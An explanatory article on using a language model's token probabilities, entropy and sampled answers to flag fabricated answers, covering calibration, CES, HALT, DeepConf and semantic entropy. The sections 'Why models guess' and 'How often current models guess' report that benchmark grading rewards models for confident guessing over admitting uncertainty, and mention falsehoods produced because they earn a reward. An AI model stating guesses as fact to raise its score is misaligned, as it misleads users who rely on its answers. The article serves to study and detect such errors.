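# Using a Language Model's Own Probabilities to Flag Fabricated Answers

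## What a model's probabilities say about its answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They sometimes make up details, such as a legal precedent or a date of birth, and write them as fluently as correct ones. This is usually called hallucination, but that word covers many different failures. A more exact term is unsupported output, meaning a statement that the model presents as fact without backing from its knowledge or from the documents supplied with the question.

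A language model computes a set of probabilities for each word it produces, and anyone with access to them can calculate the model's uncertainty at that point. A runtime monitor does this automatically while the system is in use. It scores each output and triggers an action, such as a warning to the user, when the score crosses a threshold. Its ability to catch fabricated answers depends first of all on what the probabilities measure.

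### From a question to a probability

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes in the question together with everything written so far and computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A separate procedure, decoding, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) represents these two stages as separate functions. The first maps the input and the model's parameters to a series of probability distributions, and the second maps those distributions to the finished text. The second step loses information, because the finished text doesn't show whether a token had a probability of 97% or 50%.

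The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. A probability of 0.97 has a log-probability of −0.03, 0.5 has −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.6, so log-probabilities near zero mean high confidence. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which logarithms conveniently turn into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with a probability of 0.36, or a log-probability of −1.02.

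Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens at one position. A medical question from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, can serve as an example: "What is the target of Sotorasib?" The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein involved in cancer. Suppose that the model has written "KRAS G12" and that its next-token probabilities are 1/2 for C, 1/4 for D, and 1/8 each for A and V (the numbers are invented). Entropy weights each token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability, by that same probability and adds up the results. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

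H = −Σ p log₂ p = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

Four equally likely tokens would give an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If the model gave C 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy would be only 0.24 bits. Unlike entropy, log-probability depends on which token the model writes. In the invented case, the log-probability is −0.69 for C and −2.08 for A, but the entropy is 1.75 bits either way.

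Both numbers also depend on the sampling temperature. Before softmax, the system divides every raw score by the temperature, so a value below 1 concentrates the probability on the leading tokens and a value above 1 spreads it out. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of C from 50% to 73% and lowers the entropy to 1.19 bits, while a temperature of 2 gives a probability of 37% and an entropy of 1.94 bits. At zero, decoding takes the most probable token every time, so ten identical answers are no evidence of knowledge. Settings vary in practice. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that first write out their reasoning, unless the developer recommends something else. A monitor's scores have to be computed at one fixed temperature, because changing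 the temperature changes the scores without changing what the model has learned.

With a threshold of 1 bit, a monitor would flag the 1.75-bit answer but not the 0.24-bit answer. When an answer is flagged, designers can have the system decline to answer, tell the user that the answer is unreliable, or consult a search engine or database. Farquhar and colleagues mention all three options.

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is, and only indirectly whether it is true. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings, so a model that divides its probability among them has high entropy over strings even though they all give the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues propose semantic entropy, which avoids this problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Entropy can also be high because a question has many good answers. Ou and colleagues give the example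 of creative storytelling, where one prompt has a range of equally valid continuations, and further training would not and should not remove that spread. High entropy on such prompts is not a sign of fabrication. The score is most informative on questions with one short correct answer, and researchers have done much of their testing on questions of that kind.

### Kinds of wrong answer

In the real sotorasib case, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the computer's random choices). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday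 and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Uncertainty scores should catch confabulations, because the answer can change from one run to the next only if the model spread its probability over several answers, and entropy measures that spread. But the entropy was just as high on the runs where the model correctly answered G12C, so the monitor would flag those answers too. This false alarm counts against the monitor in an evaluation, though it may be welcome in a hospital, since the correct answer was partly luck.

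Other wrong answers come out the same every time. If a model's training text repeats a common misconception, training pushes the model to give that misconception a high probability. The result is a confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives high probability or repeats across samples. Its score can be identical to that of a well-learned fact. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover these errors, systematic failures of reasoning, or falsehoods that a model produces because they earn it a reward. They also say that the method does not guarantee factuality.

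A model's answer can also contradict the documents supplied with the question, such as when a summary gives a different sales figure from the one in the accounts. Researchers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or outside reality. Kalai and colleagues illustrate intrinsic errors with a question about how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials.

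A model's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to whether its answer contradicts a source document. DeepSeek's counts varied, so a monitor comparing them would have had some evidence of a problem. But calculating entropy doesn't involve comparing the answer with the document. A model can contradict the document with low entropy if it misreads a table the same way every time, or if it repeats a figure from its training data instead of the newer one in the supplied text. Finding those errors requires checking the answer against the source.

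### Calibration and ranking

A monitor can convert its score into a confidence, an estimated probability that the answer is right. Two properties of that confidence matter, and it can have either without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% turn out to be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

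ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, and n is the total number of answers. A perfect score is zero, but the measure can miss errors because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out.

Ranking ability is how well an uncertainty score gives wrong answers higher values than right ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means it separates wrong from right perfectly. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 1.75 and 0.2 bits, and two right ones have entropies of 0.1 and 0.3 bits. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the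 AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair with the wrong answer at 0.2 bits, a confident error, and the right answer at 0.3 bits.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. If the confidence is 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 97% would catch every error. But calibration is very poor, because the average confidence is 97% and the accuracy is 50%. This gives an ECE of 0.47 if all ten answers fall in one group. If the confidence is instead 50% on all ten answers, the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the confidence doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

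Ranking matters more than calibration for flagging. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing the order leaves it unchanged. Someone with enough labelled examples can fix poor calibration afterwards by mapping each score to the accuracy observed at that level, but no such mapping can separate answers that the score failed to separate. Calibration is essential when people read the score as a probability, or when a rule such as "flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong" sets the threshold. Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on five models and evaluated ranking and calibration separately. Their survey of the field lists semantic entropy and most other methods that compare sampled answers under ranking alone. They also found that larger models tend to produce lower uncertainty estimates, so a threshold chosen for one model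 may not suit another.

### Why models guess

An unsure model often names a date instead of writing "I don't know". This has to do with its training, which has two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns only to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, by training it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards.

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their argument connects writing to a simpler task, that of labelling a statement as valid or erroneous. They use the base model's own probabilities as the labeller: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible erroneous statements. Then

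error rate ≥ 2 × (mislabelling rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is erroneous. The mislabelling rate is measured on a test set of half valid statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the true distribution of text. It measures miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small.

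For arbitrary facts, the mislabelling rate has to be high. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell the right one from the rest. The formula converts this mislabelling rate into a lower bound on the error rate. An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, which the new proof recovers, gives a value for that bound. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

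That result is about base models, though, and an assistant could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues attribute continued guessing to the way models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." A guess with a 30% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. If two models differ only in that one always guesses when unsure, that model scores higher, so developers who train for the score end up with a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, and think that adding a few hallucination tests will not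 be enough. They do grant that several post-training methods have reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The case for a monitor is that this kind of training can make a model's text sound more certain than its probabilities support. Grading acts on the text, and it rewards "30 September" over "some time in autumn". A model that never learned the date may therefore write one with no sign of doubt while still spreading its probability over many dates. A monitor can measure that spread, unless post-training has distorted it too.

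### How often current models guess

Developers have not trained the habit away. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, in which models answer without tools such as web search. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. The net score subtracts points for wrong answers and treats abstentions as neutral, much as Kalai and colleagues would like. Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses not marked correct, including abstentions.

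The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting.

| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
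| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

Greater knowledge does not lower the rate by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it guesses more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, but its rate is nearly three times as high. The gap between Google's models and the others suggests that developers can change guessing at the 50% level, which fits the explanation from grading. Incentives remain mixed even at Artificial Analysis, whose overall index, the number that makes headlines, weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding wrong guesses at 5%.

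The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of its answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and its wrong answers come to fewer than 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%. If a wrong answer cancels a right one, as the Gemini figures imply, Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. So roughly one in five of the answers Opus 5.5 gave was wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's. Everyday use probably produces fewer errors, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

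Artificial Analysis asked each model each question only once, so its hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between two kinds of wrong answer, a difference that is important for anyone building a monitor. A wrong answer may be a confabulation that would have changed on the next run, or a confident error that the model would have repeated word for word.

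## Scoring one answer from its token probabilities

The monitors that need the least computation use only the probabilities that the model computed while writing its answer. This is called single-pass scoring, because the model doesn't have to run again. A monitor has to reduce the probabilities of all the tokens to one number, and different ways of doing so can flag different answers.

### Averages and extremes

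For an answer of T tokens, let p_t be the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t, and H_t the token entropy there. The five basic scores are:

- mean negative log-probability = −(1/T) Σ_t ln p_t
- perplexity = exp(mean negative log-probability)
- least likely token = max_t (−ln p_t)
- mean entropy = (1/T) Σ_t H_t
- maximum entropy = max_t H_t

On all five measures, a higher value means more doubt. The logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so without dividing by T, long answers would look doubtful simply for being long. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability, so the two rank answers identically.

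Suppose two answers are each eight tokens long. Answer A is a fluent sentence with one uncertain date, and answer B is mildly uncertain throughout.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | seven at 0.98, the date at 0.30 | eight at 0.80 |
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.168 | 0.223 |
| Perplexity | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Least likely token | 1.204 | 0.223 |

B is more doubtful by the mean, but A is far more doubtful by the least likely token. A looks more like a fabrication, since a made-up date usually appears in a sentence whose other words the model gives high probability. B could easily be a correct answer that the model might have worded in several ways.

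The mean gets worse at finding a single bad token as answers get longer. If the same date appeared among 99 other tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, the mean would fall to 0.032, far below B's mean. The maximum produces more false alarms as answers get longer. Suppose that 2% of tokens are harmless choices of wording with a probability below 0.30. An eight-token answer then has a 15% chance of containing at least one of them, and a 100-token answer has an 87% chance, so a threshold on the maximum that works for short answers will flag most long ones.

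Entropy also reflects how the model spreads probability over the alternatives. The date in answer A has a negative log-probability of 1.204 however the other 70% is distributed. If all of that went to one rival date, the entropy is 0.61 nats. If it went evenly to 70 dates, the entropy is 3.58 nats, which is a much clearer sign that the model hasn't learned the date. But entropy doesn't reflect which token was sampled. If the model gives one token 97% and sampling picks another with 2%, the entropy at that position is only about 0.15 nats, while the negative log-probability of the written token is 3.9.

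None of the five scores distinguishes a date from a comma.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The mean and the maximum miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande et al., 2026) does this with the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES).

The builder first collects a few hundred answers from the model and has a person or another model label them. After discarding the wrong ones, the builder pools the token entropies of the rest and works out, for any value z, what share of those tokens had an entropy of z or less. That share, F₀(z), is the reference distribution. To score a new answer, the monitor looks up its mean and maximum entropy in the reference and takes the geometric mean of the two results:

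CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

Suppose an answer has a mean entropy of 0.3 nats and a maximum of 1.5. If 75% of the reference tokens are at or below 0.3 and 96% are at or below 1.5, the score is √(0.75 × 0.96) = 0.85. The look-up puts both numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, so a maximum of several nats can't dominate a mean of less than one nat.

The maximum still depends on length. If a correct answer has m tokens with entropies drawn independently from the reference, its maximum averages m/(m + 1), which is 0.89 for eight tokens and 0.99 for 100. In a long answer, the second factor is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so CES is roughly a rescaled mean.

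Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models, six open ones with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four from OpenAI, using eight question-answering datasets. That gave 80 combinations of 500 answers each, which GPT-4.1 nano labelled as faithful or hallucinated. The token entropies of wrong and right answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations. When the researchers subtracted the averages, so that only the shape of the distributions could differ, the difference was significant in all 80. But it was small. In the median case, the cumulative curves for wrong and right answers were at most 10 percentage points apart.

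In a comparison with 16 other methods, CES placed in the top group, within which the differences were not statistically significant. That group includes semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers per question. But CES scored only slightly higher than plain perplexity. The published AUROCs, averaged over the eight datasets, are 0.665 for CES and 0.660 for perplexity on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and 0.678 and 0.674 on GPT-4o mini. Results vary far more between datasets than between these two scores. On Llama 3 8B, CES ranges from 0.57 on one set of search-engine questions to 0.79 on simple arithmetic problems. These figures may overstate how well CES works, because the 500 answers that supplied the reference were also used to test it.

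Labels mattered very little for the reference. A version that pools the tokens of all answers, right and wrong, did at least as well, because both look-ups use the same rising curve, and a slightly different curve changes the spacing of the scores more than their order. Builders can therefore skip labelling at this stage, but they will need labels later to choose a threshold.

The paper also proves that the false-alarm rate falls exponentially with the length of the answer. If the threshold corresponds to a mean entropy d nats above the average for faithful answers, the rate for an answer of m tokens is at most exp(−2md²/(ln V)²), where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, d = 0.5 and a 100-token answer, the bound is 70%, which is a weak guarantee. Computing entropy over only the 20 most likely tokens replaces V with 20 and lowers the bound to 0.4%. The proof assumes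 that the entropies within an answer are independent, which Villani and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true.

They also report that CES is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens. This seriously limits its use as a fabrication monitor, since a name or date on its own is often shorter than that. CES also misses confident errors.

### HALT: reading the probabilities in order

CES ignores the order of the tokens, so a burst of uncertainty in one clause and the same uncertainty scattered over a page can get the same score. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, keep the order and train a small neural network to read it. The procedure has five steps:

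1. For every token in the answer, record the log-probability of the chosen token and of the 19 likeliest alternatives.
2. Add five calculated features: the average of the 20 log-probabilities, the rank of the chosen token, the entropy of the top 20, the entropy of the alternatives without the chosen token, and the change since the previous token in how close the choice was between the chosen token and its strongest rival.
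3. Feed the resulting 25 numbers per token into a bidirectional GRU, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step while carrying a running memory, once forwards and once backwards.
4. Keep the 15% of positions where the network's internal signal is strongest and average them. This stops a long stretch of routine text from diluting a short suspicious one.
5. Convert the average into a probability that the answer contains an error.

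The detector has about 5 million parameters, far fewer than most language models, and does not take the words as input. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on roughly 60,000 labelled responses from four kinds of task (chat, summarization, question answering and turning data into text) and tested it on ten kinds, including mathematics, code and world knowledge. They measured macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 score for wrong answers and the F1 score for right ones. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the detector flags. Because macro-F1 also includes the score for right answers, a detector that flags everything does poorly.

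HALT scored 67.0 using log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B. Lettuce, a detector 30 times larger that takes the text as input, scored 64.0, and a text classifier trained on the same data as HALT scored 61.9. Perplexity scored 34.0, barely above the 32.7 a detector would get by giving every answer the same label.

That last comparison makes perplexity look worse than it is. Macro-F1 depends on a threshold, and each method had to use one threshold for all tasks, even though typical perplexity differs between summarization and arithmetic. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, perplexity scored 26.0 in macro-F1 and HALT scored 65.7, but their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.71. A builder monitoring a single task with its own threshold should expect the gain from HALT to be smaller than in the headline figures.

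The evidence that order matters is stronger. Models trained on summary statistics of each answer reached at most 43.0, while every network that read the sequence reached at least 55.1. Length does not explain the result, since it predicts errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. Most of the benefit is available without all 20 log-probabilities per token. The score was 59.3 with one, 63.5 with five and 65.8 with ten.

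HALT is harder to move between models. The score of the detector trained on Llama fell from 67.0 to 54.0 when it was applied to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. Random guessing in proportion to the labels would score 50.7. Each model therefore needs its own detector, which takes minutes to train on one graphics card once labelled responses are available. Performance also varies a lot by task. On new answers generated by Llama, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD (questions about a passage), 0.65 on CoQA (conversational questions) and 0.59 on XSUM (news summaries). SelfCheckGPT, which compares 20 extra samples, did much worse than HALT on SQuAD but better on CoQA and XSUM.

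HALT's main advantage over SelfCheckGPT is that it needs less computation. The model already computes log-probabilities as it writes the answer, so HALT doesn't need to generate more text, and its detector adds negligible computation to a model a thousand times its size. The basic scores and CES need only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Confident loops

A model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same phrase, and it assigns each repetition a higher probability than the last. The tokens in the loop then have probabilities near 1, which lowers the answer's mean negative log-probability and mean entropy, making the answer look more reliable.

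*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi et al., 2026) shows that a more sophisticated monitor has the same weakness. The monitor keeps a running total of ln p_t + H_t and raises an alarm if the total drifts too far from zero. Because the entropy H_t is the average of −ln p, the two terms cancel on average whenever the model samples from its own distribution. The total therefore measures whether the sampled tokens were about as probable as expected, which is unrelated to the text's quality. When the model is stuck repeating itself, both terms are close to zero, so the total barely changes.

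In a test on synthetic streams of tokens, 100 of each kind, this monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams but only 42% of the confident loops. The researchers' replacement adds two signals, sudden rises in entropy and the share of recent text that consists of repeated phrases, and raises an alarm when the sum stays high. It flagged every loop and no healthy streams, though the researchers had built the streams to show exactly this mechanism.

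The replacement was less reliable on real text. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, it at first flagged more than 90% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. After the researchers recalibrated its normal score using healthy answers, about 60% of its alarms were correct, while 38% of all answers were failures. Loops were also rare, taking up at most 4% of the tokens even in failed answers. Unfinished answers were a more common problem, and up to 49% of the wrong answers from the compressed version had reached the token limit. Software can detect repeated phrases and unfinished answers directly from the text, and a monitor should check for both whatever else it measures.

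### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Averaging over the whole chain hides a short breakdown in the middle, just as it hides the date in a long answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, score the chain in pieces instead. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a measure they call token confidence:

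C_t = −(1/k) Σ_j ln p_t(j)

The sum runs over the k most likely tokens at position t. Despite the minus sign, a high value means certainty, because when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, the rest have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are very negative. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a value of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69.

DeepConf averages this over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. The chain's score is the lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over the last 2,048 tokens, called "tail confidence". Fu and colleagues use the scores to choose between many chains for the same problem. They sample 512 chains, keep the most confident 10% or 90%, and take a vote over their answers, weighted by confidence. A version that needs less computation finishes 16 chains, uses their scores to set a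 threshold, and stops any later chain whose current window average falls below it. This cut the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

Keeping only the top 10% by tail confidence gave mixed results on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT:

| Model | Competition | All 512 chains vote equally | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |
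| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 62.9% |

DeepSeek-8B improves a lot, but GPT-OSS-120B gets worse on one competition and better on the other. Discarding 90% of the chains helps when the confident ones are right and hurts when they are wrong.

The lowest-window score may only reflect chain length. In a later audit, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems. The score separated right chains from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.585 on the competition problems and 0.625 on the grade-school ones. Preferring shorter chains did better, with AUROCs of 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, the AUROCs fell to 0.486 and 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

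This happens because the score takes the minimum. Confidence drifts slowly up and down over a chain, so a longer chain has more chances to drift low, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Mallappa tested this within single chains by varying only how much of each chain counted. Going from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144 lowered the minimum by 0.74 on the competition problems. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the drift but keeps the values, reduced that drop to 0.15. Using the sliding window to stop chains early did no better than sampling fewer chains to begin with.

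The audit covers one small model, and only 31 of its competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Fu and colleagues used models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on harder problems, and the gains in the table come from tail confidence, which doesn't take a minimum. Still, any score that takes a minimum or maximum over a long text will tend to vary with the text's length, so a builder should check whether length alone works as well before building anything more complicated. Choosing the best of many chains for one problem is also easier than a monitor's task of comparing answers to different questions, because some questions produce uncertain text even when the answer is right.

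### Which models return log-probabilities

All of these methods need log-probabilities, and companies that offer commercial models decide whether to provide them through the API, the interface other software uses to reach the model. OpenAI has withdrawn them from its strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the log-probability settings for both GPT-6.2 models. *Using GPT-6* tells them to do the same for the GPT-6 family unless the reasoning effort is "none", a setting some of those models don't offer.

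| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | no |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | yes, until they shut down on 14 January 2027 |

According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer can request up to 20 alternatives per token. The API returns log-probabilities for the tokens in the visible message, but not for hidden reasoning. If the chosen token was not among the 20 most likely, the API returns −9999 instead of its log-probability. One such value in a 100-token answer raises the mean negative log-probability to about 100, so a monitor has to replace it with a sensible floor before averaging.

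All four OpenAI models in the CES tests are from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, and the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, had a shutdown date in October 2026. The published results for OpenAI's models therefore describe systems that a new product can't rely on.

Google added log-probabilities to the Gemini API on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to Google Cloud's reference documentation, a low log-probability can indicate a hallucination. The reference for LangChain, a popular library for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives for Gemini and warns that the chosen token may not be the most likely one.

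Access has been unreliable, though. In a post on Google's forum titled *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one developer said the feature had been available only intermittently for almost a year and called it "very, very inconsistent". Another reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacked the older one's logprobs settings. Anyone planning a monitor around Gemini should test the exact model and interface first. Google's format has one entry per decoding step, so comparing the number of entries with the length of the visible answer will show whether hidden reasoning is included.

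Hidden reasoning would be a problem even if a developer returned log-probabilities for the final answer. Suppose a model's reasoning alternates between two dates before settling on one. The model then generates its answer from text that already contains the choice, so the date may have a probability close to 1. A monitor without access to the reasoning would miss the earlier uncertainty.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, don't have this restriction, so builders can record log-probabilities for every token, including those in the reasoning. Mallappa logged the 20 highest log-probabilities at every position for 22 million tokens, which took 84 minutes to generate on a single consumer graphics card.

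### Scoring with a second model

Developers can use an open model to score answers from a commercial model that doesn't return log-probabilities. They give the open model the question and the finished answer, then record the probability it assigns to each token of the answer, even where it would have written a different token. This is called teacher forcing. Because the answer already exists, the model can process all its tokens at once in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them.

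HALT's main results come from this set-up. Llama 3.1 8B scored labelled responses from many different sources. The text was not especially unusual for that model, since only about 2% of the tokens fell outside its 19 most likely choices. So the method can work, but the score now measures how unlikely the text is under the *second* model, and this changes which errors the monitor can find.

If the commercial model has learned an obscure chemist's birthday and the small open model has not, the open model will give the correct date a low probability and the monitor will raise a false alarm. The more facts the commercial model has learned that the open model hasn't, the more often this will happen. If both models learned the same misconception, both will give the wrong answer a high probability and the monitor will miss the error. But if the commercial model gives a wrong date a high probability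 and the open model has learned the right one, the open model will give the wrong date a low probability. The monitor will then catch an error it would have missed using the commercial model's own log-probabilities.

Builders should give the scoring model the same input as the commercial model that wrote the answer, including any documents supplied with the question. Otherwise, the scoring model will assign low probabilities to correct details from those documents. Builders should also set the threshold using text from the same commercial model, because an unfamiliar style can raise the score throughout an answer even when nothing in it is wrong.

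The other way to work around missing log-probabilities is to ask the commercial model the same question several times and compare the answers. This requires only the text of the answers, but developers have to pay for each extra one. With the GPT-6.2 models, they also have to accept OpenAI's sampling temperature, because they must leave out that setting too.

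## Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings

Asking a model the same question several times also avoids the problem of hidden reasoning, because the model reasons from scratch in each run and may reach a different answer. But the monitor has to determine whether two answers mean the same thing, since a model can express one fact in many ways.

### Why wording inflates entropy

Suppose a model has learned a fact thoroughly but divides its probability equally among four ways of phrasing it. The entropy over those four strings is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the model divides its probability on another question equally between two dates, each phrased only one way, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A monitor that used this entropy to measure doubt would rate the well-learned fact as twice as doubtful as the date the model is guessing.

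Entropy over strings is the sum of two parts:

H(strings) = H(meanings) + H(wordings, given the meaning)

In the first case, the uncertainty about meaning is 0 nats and the uncertainty about wording is 1.39 nats. In the second, they are 0.69 and 0. Only uncertainty about meaning suggests a made-up answer. Uncertainty about wording tends to grow with length, because a sentence can vary in more ways than a name can. Semantic entropy estimates only the uncertainty about meaning. The usual procedure comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which revised a 2023 version.

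### Computing semantic entropy

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Give each group a probability.
4. Compute the entropy of those probabilities.

The second step puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The comparison must include the question, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

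A natural language inference (NLI) model can make this judgement. It is a small model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues tried one called DeBERTa-large, but for sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers therefore take 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with up to two entailment checks per comparison.

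There are two ways to do the third step. The weighted version uses the probabilities of the sampled answers:

P(C) = Σ_{s in C} p(s) / Σ_{all s} p(s)

Here C is a group and p(s) is the exponential of the mean log-probability of the tokens in answer s. Taking the mean stops long answers from counting for less, though Farquhar and colleagues admit that it has little theoretical justification. The discrete version ignores the probabilities and counts answers. If n_C of the M samples fall into group C, then

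P(C) = n_C / M

The last step is the same for both:

semantic entropy = −Σ_C P(C) ln P(C)

Suppose ten answers to a question about a birthday fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The discrete version gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats

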